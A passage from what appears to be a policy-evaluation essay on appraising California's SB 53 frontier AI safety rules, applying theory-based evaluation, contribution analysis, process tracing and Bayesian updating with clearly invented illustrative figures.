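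Compliance leads to a changed decision only through several smaller steps. Staff have to test the model before the launch date and get results clear enough to compare with the limit in the framework. Somebody has to take those results to a person with the power to stop the launch, and that person has to think that ignoring the framework would be worse than missing the date. The decision also has to differ from the one the company would have made without the law. Cook's objection, that watching the steps doesn't show what would have happened anyway, therefore applies to this link as well as to the final outcome. But it is easier to find out whether one company would have launched a model on a given date without the law than how many catastrophes a state would have had.

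The earlier examples gave a rule a four in ten chance of working. A four-link chain reaches that if each link holds about 80% of the time, given that the ones before it held. If three links instead hold 90% of the time and the changed decision only 30%, the whole chain holds about 22% of the time. Making compliance certain would raise that to 24%, while increasing the chance of a changed decision to 60% would raise it to 44%. These figures are invented, but they show why an appraiser should not spend most of their time reading published frameworks.

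Compliance is the link in a rule's causal chain that officials can most easily see and influence. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for federal evaluators, programmes tend to have the most control over the early links and the least over the later ones. California, for example, can fine a company that publishes nothing, but it has much less influence over whether a safeguard works and almost none over what a criminal group does with a model from another country.

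The people who designed a rule know what they intended, but they are the least likely to list the ways it could fail, so they shouldn't write the chain alone. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, recommends consulting widely, including people whom the policy affects. For frontier AI rules, the people writing the chain should include company engineers and lawyers, security researchers who have broken safeguards, and someone who opposed the bill. The *Magenta Book* also suggests writing a "negative programme theory", a list of the reasons why each step might not happen. The last column of the table is a short version of such a list.

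These people may hold different theories without knowing it. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers. Their efforts could cancel out. Inside an AI company, the head of safety may think the framework exists to restrain the product team, while the lawyers think it exists to protect the company in court. The safety team would then want precise promises that the lawyers would want to remove.

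### Two theories of the same document

An appraiser should write down at least two complete theories of how the framework duty works. One, which we can call the release theory, is that the duty changes release decisions. Before the law, a company could quietly drop a commitment that threatened a launch. Now the commitment is public, breaking it is illegal, and the law protects safety staff who report certain concerns. An executive who learns that a model has crossed a limit therefore delays the launch or adds a safeguard.

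The other is the paperwork theory, in which the company's lawyers write down what it already does, in terms loose enough to cover whatever it may want to do next year. Safety staff spend weeks on the framework, but the same people decide on launches for the same reasons as before, and somebody later adjusts the framework to match their decisions.

Weiss's job-training example shows why the alternative should be stated in full. The programme's sponsors assume that young people lack skills. If the real problem is a shortage of jobs, the programme could teach everyone perfectly and still leave them unemployed. Good attendance figures would fit both explanations. Similarly, both theories of the framework duty predict that companies will publish on time, update their documents and hire more compliance staff, so this evidence doesn't help an appraiser choose between them.

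When people hold competing theories of change, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests concentrating on the points where the theories differ. The release and paperwork theories lead to different predictions when a company has reasons both to stop and to carry on, for example when a test result crosses a limit two weeks before a launch or staff have not finished a test that the framework promises. An uneventful launch provides very little evidence for one theory over the other, because the company would have gone ahead under either.

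### Where each theory would hold

The two theories could both be true, of different companies or of the same company in different months. *Realist evaluation*, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*, is mainly concerned with this kind of variation. Realist evaluators ask what works, for whom and in what circumstances. TASO's *Realist evaluation*, a briefing from an English body that studies access to higher education, quotes their central claim that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". Realist evaluators therefore write each theory as a context, a mechanism and an outcome, which together are called a context-mechanism-outcome configuration.

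A mechanism in this sense is how people respond to a resource, such as a training session, a form or a published framework, rather than the resource itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat illustrates this with a midwife-led programme to help women stop smoking. Warnings about harm to an unborn baby may work best on pregnant women who have no children yet. Young women who aren't pregnant may ignore those warnings but respond to a message about their self-image.

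Frontier AI frameworks seem likely to work differently depending on how closely rivals are competing with the company and whether the government has staff who can judge a risk assessment.

| Competition | Regulator's expertise | Likely response inside the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Executives expect hard questions and can afford a delay | The framework changes some launches |
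| Strong | High | Staff look for a defensible reading that allows the launch | Small changes, such as an extra safeguard; more legal work |
| Weak | Low | The safety team quotes the framework in internal arguments | Changes only where executives already listen to the safety team |
| Strong | Low | Lawyers keep commitments vague and nobody challenges them | More documents, same launches |

Some of these hypotheses are easy to dispute. For example, competition might encourage compliance if large customers chose suppliers partly on their safety record. Fear of a fine is probably not the main motive in any row. SB 53's largest penalty, $1 million per violation, is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with the heavier duties. If the law changes behavior, the reasons are more likely to be embarrassment, the risk of lawsuits, and staff who can now say that the company would be breaking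 the law.

Writing down the contexts also lets an appraiser treat each launch as a separate case, because competition changes from month to month. Seven companies with four important launches a year would provide 28 cases, some under pressure and some not. The cases would not be independent, since the same executives would make many of the decisions, but an appraiser could compare how a company behaved when it was ahead with how it behaved when it was behind. Realist evaluators expect to revise their theories after such comparisons. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* explains that they look for the configuration that best accounts for the pattern of outcomes and compare it with their initial theory.

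Realist evaluation is somewhat awkward for legislators because its practitioners are less interested in whether a programme worked overall. The UK government's *Brief introduction to realist evaluation* advises against the method where only the net effect matters. A legislature can't keep SB 53 for cautious companies and repeal it for reckless ones, but it can use the findings to change the context, for instance by paying for regulators who understand the tests.

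Evaluators who agree that writing theories down is useful still disagree about what a theory is. Weiss tends to see it as a sequence of steps from the programme's first action to its goal, with the participants' responses in between. Huey-Tsyh Chen, who published *Theory-Driven Evaluations* in 1990, looks for the intervening process that connects a programme to its result. Astbury (2010) compared Chen's approach with Pawson and Tilley's realist one and found lingering confusion about what counts as a mechanism. Someone using Weiss's approach might record only the step "the company delayed the launch", while a realist would also want to know what the executive was thinking.

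### Can a randomised trial be realist?

Pawson and Tilley developed their approach partly to criticise experiments, which they thought removed the context that makes programmes work. Chris Bonell and colleagues, public health researchers in Britain, accepted much of the criticism but did not reject trials. They proposed a "realist randomised controlled trial", which would assign a programme at random and also study how, where and for whom it worked.

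Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) argued in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?* that they cannot. A trial can measure whether an intermediate quantity changes along with the outcome, but they did not consider that quantity a mechanism. They saw mechanisms as hidden responses that depend on the setting, and thought that turning them into separate variables destroys the combinations realists want to explain. They also thought that a trial could test only a few simple combinations at a time. In *The possibility of critical realist randomised controlled trials*, Porter, McConnell and Reid (2017) agreed that trials don't fit Pawson and Tilley's approach, but thought they could fit critical realism, a related philosophy.

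Results from INCLUSIVE, a three-year trial in English secondary schools, made the argument more concrete. Schools in one group received an anti-bullying programme that included joint staff and student committees, lessons in social skills, and meetings between bullies and their victims. Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022), in *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, report that after 36 months students in those schools were bullied less than students in the comparison schools, though aggressive behaviour did not differ. The researchers had expected the programme to work by strengthening students' commitment to school, but they found no evidence for this when they analysed all the schools together.

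Warren and colleagues then looked at different kinds of schools separately. In schools with strong leadership, little bullying at the start and an inclusive atmosphere, students' sense of belonging did seem to account for part of the improvement. Bullying fell in other schools too, but not through belonging. The average across all schools had hidden this mechanism because it operated in only some of them. They admit that many of these analyses were not in the original plan, so the finding needs confirming.

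Van Belle and colleagues are right that a questionnaire score for belonging is not the same as what goes on in a student's head. But Warren and colleagues make the stronger practical argument, because their trial revealed mistakes that interviews alone would have missed. They had predicted that poorer students would benefit more, but poorer students did not. Staff and students also gave convincing accounts of how the programme worked, but some of the mechanisms that people expected to matter most had only an average effect or none.

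This is a problem for anyone judging frontier AI rules by their mechanisms. The earlier arithmetic showed that a trial with seven companies could detect very little, so an appraiser will rely much more on people's accounts. A safety engineer who says the framework changed a launch may be honest but wrong about why the launch changed.

### Mayne's contribution analysis

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne offered a more structured way to reach a conclusion without a comparison group, called *contribution analysis*. Evaluators use it to judge whether a programme made a difference alongside other causes, rather than how much of the result it produced alone. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that Mayne introduced the idea in 1999 to get more use out of routine performance data. By 2011 he was presenting it as an alternative to experiments for complex programmes.

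The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says a contribution claim needs four kinds of evidence. The programme must have a plausible theory of change that the main participants accept. Its activities must have taken place. The expected chain of results must have occurred, its assumptions must have held, and the final outcomes must have been observed. The evaluator must have assessed other influences and either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged their contribution.

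For the framework duty, the appraiser would start with a narrow question, such as whether SB 53 contributed to any decision to delay or restrict a model in 2026. After writing the release and paperwork theories, the appraiser would collect existing evidence, including the companies' voluntary frameworks from before the law. The appraiser would then write the strongest case that the law contributed and test it against other explanations, such as a technical fault, a customer's demands or the EU's rules. Only then would the appraiser collect new evidence, mainly on the weak points, and rewrite the case. A table can help by listing, for each link, the evidence for and against it, the source and its strength.

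This method is more demanding than telling a plausible story about a law, but one limit here is that it requires observed final outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare for that. The appraiser can make a contribution claim about launch decisions, and perhaps about particular risks, but not about catastrophes. The last links in the causal chain have to rest on other research, such as evidence on whether a safeguard stops people from getting help with a weapon.

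The UK government also warns against using contribution analysis where implementation or outcomes vary widely, because the method assesses average effects. Seven companies that each wrote their own framework are likely to vary widely. An appraiser would do better to make a separate claim for each company, or even for each launch, than a single claim for the whole law.

The third limit is the work the method requires. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced users, Delahais and Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. A legislature can manage with a few if it chooses them well. It should probably start with the link from compliance to a changed decision, given the arithmetic above.

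Mayne's approach overlaps with the realists', but he did not think much of their vocabulary. He wrote in a work published after his death, "I have always found discussions on mechanisms confusing." Realists look for a general kind of human response, while Mayne preferred to list the specific events and conditions that each link in the causal chain needs, and to treat the programme as one part of a package of causes. His list is easier to check for a law that covers only a few companies, though it can fail to explain why the same condition has different effects at two of them. An appraiser can reasonably use his method to set out the chain and add the realists' contexts where the companies differ.

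### What the official guidance supports

The British and Canadian governments both recommend theory-based methods when experiments are impractical. The UK government considers an experiment less feasible when a policy mostly consolidates existing good practice, changes over time, starts everywhere at once, or has effects that build up slowly, or when the sample is too small. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI rules. The UK government recommends theory-based methods when evaluators can't construct a suitable comparison, or when several policies are operating together, as they are here.

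Both governments make fairly strong claims for what the methods can show. The UK government thinks they can confirm whether a policy had an effect in the intended direction and explain why, but it doesn't expect a precise estimate of the effect's size. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat likewise accepts that evidence for each step in a chain can support a causal conclusion, and treats the lack of a measured effect size as a drawback. Weiss was more modest, writing in a piece for the Harvard Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going* that evaluators who can follow a programme through its expected steps may claim "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation".

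Both governments attach conditions to these endorsements, and neither thinks it is enough to watch the steps operate. The UK government wants evidence specific enough to test the theory, several independent sources, outside criticism, and the elimination of other causes. The Canadian definition of a contribution claim includes observed final outcomes. A legislature that keeps a rule because its steps are visibly working therefore has less evidence than either government would accept as proof of an effect.

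In some simple cases, the UK government accepts direct observation instead of a comparison. If engineers bring a water supply to a village and its residents spend less time fetching water, no comparison with a second village is needed to explain the change. A few launch decisions could be almost as clear. If an executive approved a launch, learned that the framework required one more test, and postponed the launch in writing for that reason, an appraiser would have good grounds for crediting the framework with the delay. The law would not necessarily deserve credit, since the company might have kept the same framework voluntarily.

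The Canadian guidance also describes a lighter version. The evaluator confirms that the design makes sense, that the activities took place and that some early results appeared, and then interviews a few people. A busy legislative committee would probably review SB 53 in much this way. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat intends the lighter version for programmes whose failure would have little impact, which isn't true of a rule against catastrophes.

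Practice has often fallen short of the guidance. Looking back after ten years at a 1997 article by Weiss, the evaluation researcher Patricia Rogers commented on the "often simplistic uses" of programme theory (Rogers, in *Theory-Based Evaluation*). *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six published evaluations and found that they did not always explain how the data related to the theory. In at least one case, though, the method did identify unnecessary parts of a programme, which would be valuable to learn about a law that may only add documents.

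Publishing the theory before collecting the evidence takes little work and helps guard against finding a mechanism after the fact. The UK government recommends this for evaluations generally, with a dated plan and an explanation of any later change. An appraiser of SB 53 could publish both theories, the table of contexts and the questions for each link in a few pages.

### When the steps were not carried out, and when they were

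Suppose an appraiser spends two years on the framework duty and finds no launch that it changed. This could be an *implementation failure*, where people did not carry out the rule's steps, or a *theory failure*, where they did but the expected result did not follow. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* explains, in discussing disappointing health programmes, that the two are hard to tell apart without a strong study of how the programme operated.

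Telling them apart starts with comparing the planned programme with the actual one. *How to develop a theory-driven evaluation design?* describes how evaluators did this at each site of a sexual health programme for young people in West Africa. They asked what staff had delivered, how they had delivered it and what the results were. For the framework duty, evaluators would make the same comparison at each of the seven companies.

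If all seven companies published a framework, but only three made commitments precise enough to test and only two of those ran their tests before launch, then the release theory has been fairly tested at only two of the seven. Suppose that a working framework has a 30% chance of changing at least one launch at a given company over the two years. Even if the release theory is right, an appraiser would find no changed launches at either company about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If all seven had followed precise frameworks, finding none would be much stronger evidence against the theory, because it would happen only about 8% of the time if the theory were right.

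The remedy depends on how the rule failed. If companies skipped the tests, the state can enforce the law, hire people to check, or require an outside audit, as Illinois will from 2028. Repealing the law would discard a theory that nobody had tested. But if companies ran every test on time and launched exactly as they would have anyway, stricter enforcement would not change those decisions. The legislature would need to replace the rule, for example with one that sets the limits itself, or repeal it.

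Theory failure can also happen later in the chain. The framework might change a launch without reducing the risk because the added safeguard is easy to get around, a problem that better safeguards might solve. It might also reduce the risk from one company's model while a rival offers the same ability. Improving a single company's framework would not help in that case, so the rule would need to cover more companies.

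Vague frameworks are harder to classify as failures of implementation or of theory. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, so a company that writes a loose framework and follows it may have done everything the legislature asked, even if the framework is poor. In that case the theory failed, because it assumed that companies with this freedom would make precise commitments. The legislature would have to amend the law, because inspectors can't enforce precision that the law doesn't require. New York has a little more room, because its new office can write further rules without new legislation.

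## Choosing observations that could show the mechanism working or failing

After writing down the release theory and the paperwork theory, an appraiser needs to decide what to look for. Published frameworks, new compliance staff and other signs of activity are easy to find, but both theories predict them, so finding them doesn't show which theory is right.

For each possible observation, the appraiser needs to estimate how probable it is if the rule works and how probable it is if the rule doesn't. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. An observation with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence about whether the rule works, however much effort went into producing it.

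A published framework is only weak evidence that SB 53 works. Suppose a large developer has a 95% chance of publishing one if the law works and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The figures are invented, but the two probabilities should be close because the law requires publication and the major developers were already publishing frameworks before it did.

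### Making the theory specific enough to leave traces

Observations with higher ratios are hard to find while the theory is still vague. EBA (2021), a report from a Swedish government committee that studies foreign aid, describes evaluators who started with the claim that a toolkit for analysing cities had influenced the municipality of Amman, in Jordan, which was too vague to test. Interviews narrowed the claim to influence on the city's resilience strategy, and the evaluators then noticed that the toolkit had come out a month after the strategy.

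The influence turned out to have come from an earlier draft of the toolkit. The final claim was that the draft's templates had been used to design interviews by a research team, whose recommendations then went into the strategy. The evaluators could check this by comparing the interview questions with the draft.

"SB 53 has made companies more careful" is as vague as the first claim about Amman. A testable version might be that a particular company postponed a particular model in March because staff had not finished a test its framework required, and that executives would have released it anyway if breaking the framework had been legal. If that is true, there should be a launch calendar with a changed date, a test log with a gap, and probably an email giving the reason. Evaluators at the World Bank recommend asking what traces each action in a theory of change might have left.

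### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

Political scientists judge how much such traces count as evidence using tests from *process tracing*, a method of working out what caused what from evidence within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains the four standard tests using "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head.

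A *hoop test* is one that a theory has to pass to stay in contention. In the story, Simpson owned a possible weapon, so he remains a suspect, but many innocent people own one too. Finding a *smoking gun* strongly supports a theory, though failing to find one does the theory little harm. Somebody drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry. A *straw in the wind* makes a theory slightly more or less likely. A *doubly decisive* test confirms a theory that passes it and eliminates one that fails.

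The table gives a pair of likelihood ratios for each test, using invented probabilities for the framework duty. When the appraiser looks for an observation and doesn't find it, the ratio is the probability of not finding it if the rule works, divided by the probability of not finding it if the rule doesn't work.

| Test | Example | Chance if the rule works | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
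|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Staff finished the promised tests before launch | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | A dated memo postpones a launch to avoid breaking the law | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Straw in the wind | Safety staff describe launch meetings as more careful than before | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Doubly decisive | A company under heavy competition holds back a model that has crossed a limit | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

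Suppose the appraiser initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule works. Finding the memo would raise that to 90%, while not finding it would lower it only to 26%. Passing the hoop test would raise the estimate only to 45%, while failing it would lower it to 4%. Hoop tests also usually take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first. If staff never ran the promised tests, there is little point in spending months looking for memos.

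Evaluations rarely have doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, according to BetterEvaluation. Investigators can sometimes get the same effect by combining weaker tests. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes rules out Simpson and suicide as explanations for Straker's death, which leaves the horse. Several straws in the wind, clues that are suggestive but not decisive, suggest that the horse kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

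Collier warns against treating these categories as rigid. His example is a surgical knife that Straker, a horse trainer, was carrying. Someone who finds this extraordinary will treat the knife as a smoking gun, and someone who finds it merely odd will treat it as a straw in the wind. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015) and other later work put the tests on a continuous scale. That is more useful here, because an appraiser and a sceptic can argue more productively about whether a ratio is 5 or 20 than about which metaphor applies.

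### Working through the update

Using likelihood ratios to revise an estimate is called *Bayesian updating*. Evaluators have combined it with process tracing. For example, BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes an assessment of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana that used both. Updating on every piece of evidence would be tedious, but it is manageable for the two or three observations that matter most.

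This example uses a starting estimate, or *prior*, of 30% that the framework duty works, meaning that it reduces the risk of serious harm. That is between the estimates of roughly 40% and 22% from the two invented versions of the four-link chain. At 30%, 300 of 1,000 such rules would work and 700 wouldn't.

With the probabilities given earlier, a developer publishes a framework under 285 of the 300 working rules and 630 of the 700 useless ones. Of these 915 rules, 285, or 31%, work. Seeing a published framework, the most visible result of SB 53, therefore raises an appraiser's estimate that the rule works by one percentage point, from 30% to 31%.

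Next, the appraiser searches for a documented release decision that changed because of the rule. Suppose a thorough search would find one for 40% of working rules and 10% of useless ones. The 40% is low because executives can delay a model without writing down why, and companies may refuse to hand over their emails. The 10% is above zero because a company may credit its framework for a delay that had a technical cause, or may delay a launch to add a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

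The search would find a changed decision for 114 of the 285 working rules and 63 of the 630 useless ones. If the appraiser finds one, the estimated chance that the rule works rises to 114 out of 177, or 64%. If the appraiser finds none, 171 working rules and 567 useless ones remain, and the estimate falls to 23%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prior, *s* the probability of the observation if the rule works, and *f* its probability if the rule doesn't, then:

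probability that the rule works, given the observation = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When the appraiser looked for something and didn't find it, 1 − *s* replaces *s* and 1 − *f* replaces *f*.

The better the search, the more a failure to find anything should lower the estimate. An appraiser who only reads press releases might find a changed decision for 5% of working rules and 2% of useless ones, so finding nothing would lower the estimate from 31% to 30%. An appraiser who can demand internal documents might find one for 80% of working rules and 20% of useless ones, so finding nothing would lower it to 10%. EBA describes this as the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. Before concluding that a rule changed no launches, a legislature should ask whether anyone had the access needed to find a changed launch.

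A 64% estimate also doesn't show how much good the rule does. Process tracing, like other theory-based methods, cannot estimate the size of an effect, according to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from a development research institute. The same memo could exist whether the rule prevents one disaster in a thousand or half of them.

### When silence counts as evidence

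In "Silver Blaze", a dog stays silent on the night somebody takes the horse. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, which makes Straker a more likely culprit. Collier classifies this clue as a straw in the wind. The dog's silence is a clue only because somebody came that night, and it would not have been one on a night when nobody came.

Incident-reporting rules have the same problem. A year without reports could mean that companies are hiding incidents or that they had none to report. The appraiser needs a *triggering event*, an occasion on which the rule's mechanism should visibly act. For a reporting duty, that is an incident the company ought to report. For the framework duty, it might be a test result that crosses a limit shortly before a launch.

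Suppose again that the prior is 30%, this time for the narrower claim that a reporting duty makes companies disclose incidents they would otherwise keep quiet. Suppose also that companies report 80% of reportable incidents if the duty works and 20% if it doesn't, and that there is a 10% chance that a reportable incident happened this year. If the duty works, the chance of seeing no report is 92%, which combines a 90% chance of no incident with a 2% chance of an unreported one. If the duty doesn't work, the chance is 98%. A year without reports therefore lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 29%.

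| What the appraiser knows | Estimate that the reporting duty works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| No report, and a 10% chance that an incident happened | 29% |
| No report, and a 90% chance that an incident happened | 13% |
| No report, and an incident certainly happened | 10% |
| One incident, reported | 63% |
| Two unrelated incidents, both reported | 87% |

An appraiser can therefore learn more from two triggering events than from many years without any. Counting outcomes was slow because the appraiser had to wait until about 20 incidents would have happened without the rule. Checking how companies respond requires far fewer incidents, but it only covers the reporting step, and a company could report everything promptly to an office where nobody reads the reports.

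However, the events that outsiders hear about are not typical. If an incident has a victim outside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, the company may report it because the news will come out anyway. Even under a useless duty, the chance of a report might then be 60% instead of 20%, and a report would raise the estimate only from 30% to 36%. The best triggering events are those a company could have kept quiet. They are also the hardest for an appraiser to discover, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and give auditors access to internal records.

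### Keeping the probabilities honest

All these probabilities are judgements, and an appraiser who wants a particular answer can usually get it by adjusting them. For example, an appraiser who has found a memo about a postponed launch may decide that such a memo could hardly exist unless the law worked. The appraiser should therefore write down and date the probabilities before looking for evidence. *Theory-Based Designs*, a set of training slides from the UK government's Evaluation Task Force, also puts the probabilities before the observations when it describes Bayesian updating.

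According to EBA, people who want to confirm a theory tend to underestimate how likely the evidence would be if the theory were false, because they forget or ignore other explanations. That makes ordinary evidence look like a smoking gun. They also tend to underestimate how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true, since a low estimate protects the theory when the evidence doesn't turn up. EBA therefore treats high estimates of both probabilities as more credible than low ones when whoever commissioned the evaluation has a stake in a positive result. The office of a governor who signed the law and the agency that runs the reporting channel both have such a stake.

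A sceptic should estimate how likely each observation would be if the rule didn't work. The Evaluation Task Force advises evaluators to "ask a cynic" whether the links in their argument hold up. For SB 53, that could be a lawyer who opposed the bill and knows how companies write documents for regulators. But a sceptic could make any evidence worthless by claiming that a useless rule would produce it just as often. The sceptic should therefore have to explain how the evidence would arise under a useless rule, for example by naming other reasons a company might record a delay as a safety decision. If the two sides still disagree, the appraiser can run the calculation with both figures.

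The rival theory also needs a real test. TASO recommends being equally tough on every explanation, though an evaluator who can quickly rule one out needn't spend long on it. An evaluator who interviews only safety teams is mostly testing the release theory, because those teams are the most likely to have seen the framework matter. Product managers might attribute the same delays to late hardware or a slow translation team.

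Statements by the companies are weak evidence. A company may announce that its framework changed a launch whether or not it did, because the claim makes the company look responsible and may discourage stricter laws. If the chance of such an announcement is 70% when the rule works and 50% when it doesn't, the announcement is only 1.4 times as likely when the rule works. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. If a lobbyist who wants SB 53 repealed admits that the law delayed a model, there are few explanations other than that it did.

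The appraiser also has to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. A memo, an interview with the executive who wrote it and a paragraph in the company's annual report may all describe one delay. Treating each as a separate observation with a ratio of 4 would raise the estimate from 31% to 97%, instead of to about 64%. For each new item, the appraiser should ask how much more probable it is if the rule works than if it doesn't, given what is already known. The executive will very likely repeat the memo's contents in an interview whether or not the rule works.

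Five independent straws in the wind, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a 30% estimate to 76%. To be independent, they would have to come from different companies and different kinds of source, which is hard to achieve when seven companies hire from one another and share several law firms.

People also make the opposite mistake of reacting too little to good evidence. EBA describes an experiment in which participants chose one of two bags without knowing which it was. One held 700 red and 300 blue balls, and the other held the reverse. Participants drew eight red balls and four blue ones, putting each back before the next draw. On average, they then estimated about a 70% chance that they had the mostly red bag. The correct answer is 97%. A legislator who has long believed that SB 53 is useless may dismiss a strong memo in the same way, and doing the arithmetic helps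 prevent that.

### How far the answer moves

The next table repeats the calculation for the framework duty with different inputs. Each row also includes the small effect of the published framework.

| Inputs | Changed decision found | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 64% | 23% |
| Prior of 10% | 32% | 7% |
| Prior of 50% | 81% | 41% |
| Sceptic expects to find a changed decision under 30% of useless rules | 38% | 28% |
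| Enthusiast expects to find one under 2% of useless rules | 90% | 22% |
| Full access to documents (80% if the rule works, 20% if not) | 64% | 10% |

If the appraiser finds a changed decision, the estimate is 38% on the sceptic's assumptions and 90% on the enthusiast's. If the search finds nothing, the two estimates are much closer, at 28% and 22%. This suggests spending most of the effort on examining alternative explanations for whatever the search finds. Better access to documents helps mainly by making a failed search more informative.

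Single figures like 40% and 10% also look more precise than they are. EBA offers a scale that translates verbal judgements into ranges. Being "more confident than not" that something will stay unseen corresponds to a 30% to 50% probability of seeing it, and "high confidence" corresponds to 5% to 15%. The figures in the worked example happen to be the midpoints of these ranges. Using the ends of the ranges instead, finding a changed decision would put the estimate between 48% and 82%, and finding none would put it between 19% and 27%.

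Someone presenting this to a committee should give the ranges. If 48% and 82% would lead to the same vote, there is no need to argue about where between them the truth lies. The estimate a legislature should require before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Can evidence of a mechanism establish a cause?

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind could ever be enough to establish that a rule caused an improvement. Revillard's *Policy Evaluation* distinguishes the two ways of thinking about causes behind this dispute. Researchers can show *whether* A causes B by comparing what happens with and without A, or show *how* A causes B by following the process that connects them.

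In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers must show both that it makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism linking the two is responsible for that difference. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. For smoking and lung cancer, researchers can show that cancer rates fall when people stop smoking, and they can also trace how smoke damages cells. Williamson later clarified that researchers *normally* need both kinds of evidence.

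Yafeng Shan and Williamson extended the Russo-Williamson thesis to the social sciences in 2021 (Ghiara 2022, *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences*). Their view, called *evidential pluralism*, is that studies mixing statistical and qualitative methods are better than studies using only one, because they can provide evidence both that a cause and its effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them.

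Ghiara, who defends the thesis, gives an example from research on civil wars. Statistical studies had found that countries rich in natural resources had more civil wars, but the political scientist Michael Ross suspected that something else, such as a weak rule of law, might cause both the wars and the dependence on resources. He examined thirteen wars for seven possible mechanisms and found five of them, along with four he had not expected. Ross concluded that the link was causal, but the nine mechanisms would have been much less convincing without the correlation.

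The evidence for SB 53 is incomplete by this standard. An evaluator might trace the mechanism through several launches but would still have no comparison group.

François Claveau objected that social scientists sometimes accept a causal claim on evidence of a mechanism alone. Economists accepted that stricter conditions for receiving unemployment benefit reduce unemployment, although they had no measure of strictness comparable across countries. Ghiara offers several replies. The economists' studies of the mechanism, together with some randomised trials, may have been good enough to also show that stricter conditions made a difference. The economists may not have regarded the claim as established, since one review said only that stricter requirements were "likely" to get people into jobs faster. Or the case may be an exception.

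Each reply is plausible, but it is hard to refute a thesis with a single example when the thesis allows exceptions and lets mechanism studies count as evidence of a difference. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, had already found the original wording ambiguous, including about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. Illari concluded that the stronger readings fail and that two weaker ones deserve support.

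Ghiara's distinction between kinds of evidence and kinds of study helps an appraiser. In the earlier example, an executive postpones an approved launch over an unfinished test. That one case gives evidence of the mechanism and of the difference it made, because the approval shows what would have happened without the requirement. So for the link from compliance to a changed decision, an appraiser might satisfy both halves of the thesis without a comparison group. That is much harder for the link from a changed decision to fewer disasters.

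Julian Reiss argued that researchers can find a real mechanism and a correlation and still be wrong about the overall effect. Suppose violent television makes some viewers more aggressive, because they start to confuse it with reality, but deters others from violence, and the two effects cancel out. If some unmeasured factor also makes violent people watch more of it, researchers will find a mechanism and a correlation, and wrongly conclude that violent television increases violence overall. Ghiara replies that these researchers never properly showed that violent television made a difference, since they had not ruled out a common cause, and that the thesis only promises to make such mistakes less likely.

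That is a fair defence of the thesis, but Reiss's example is more worrying for someone who has evidence of the mechanism and no correlation to check it against. SB 53 could lead one company to delay a dangerous model while engineers at another stop writing down problems that a regulator might read. An appraiser who finds the delay could still be wrong to conclude that the law reduces risk. The search therefore has to cover ways a rule might do harm, and the probabilities should refer to its overall effect.

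Reiss also thinks that "cause" has several meanings, so evidence of a mechanism supports a claim about mechanisms and statistical evidence supports a claim about probabilities. Ghiara answers that social scientists generally treat both as evidence for the same causal claim. An appraiser can distinguish "the framework delayed two launches" from "the law reduces risk" without accepting Reiss's whole theory. A legislator who hears good evidence for the first claim may easily mistake it for evidence for the second.

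In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), Jeremy Howick argues that medical researchers with high-quality controlled studies don't need to know the mechanism, which contradicts Russo and Williamson. Howick also thinks that reasoning from mechanisms is more error-prone than its supporters assume, but defends it where people can overcome the problems. Howick counts only the inference someone draws from a mechanism as evidence, not the mechanism itself.

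Howick's position suits frontier AI rules fairly well, because good controlled studies are not available and the question becomes whether the reasoning about mechanisms is sound enough. That reasoning is strongest over short causal steps, such as from an unfinished test to a postponed launch, and much weaker over the whole chain from a published document to a disaster that didn't happen. Results from other industries don't remove the difficulty, since *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) identifies four often overlooked problems with using mechanisms to apply the results of controlled studies to new populations.

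These philosophers are mostly arguing about when researchers may regard a causal claim as *established*. A legislature can act before then. Someone who accepts the Russo-Williamson thesis could still believe that SB 53 has a 64% chance of working and vote to keep it, so long as nobody tells the public that the law has been proved to work.

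## A worked appraisal of California's incident-reporting duty

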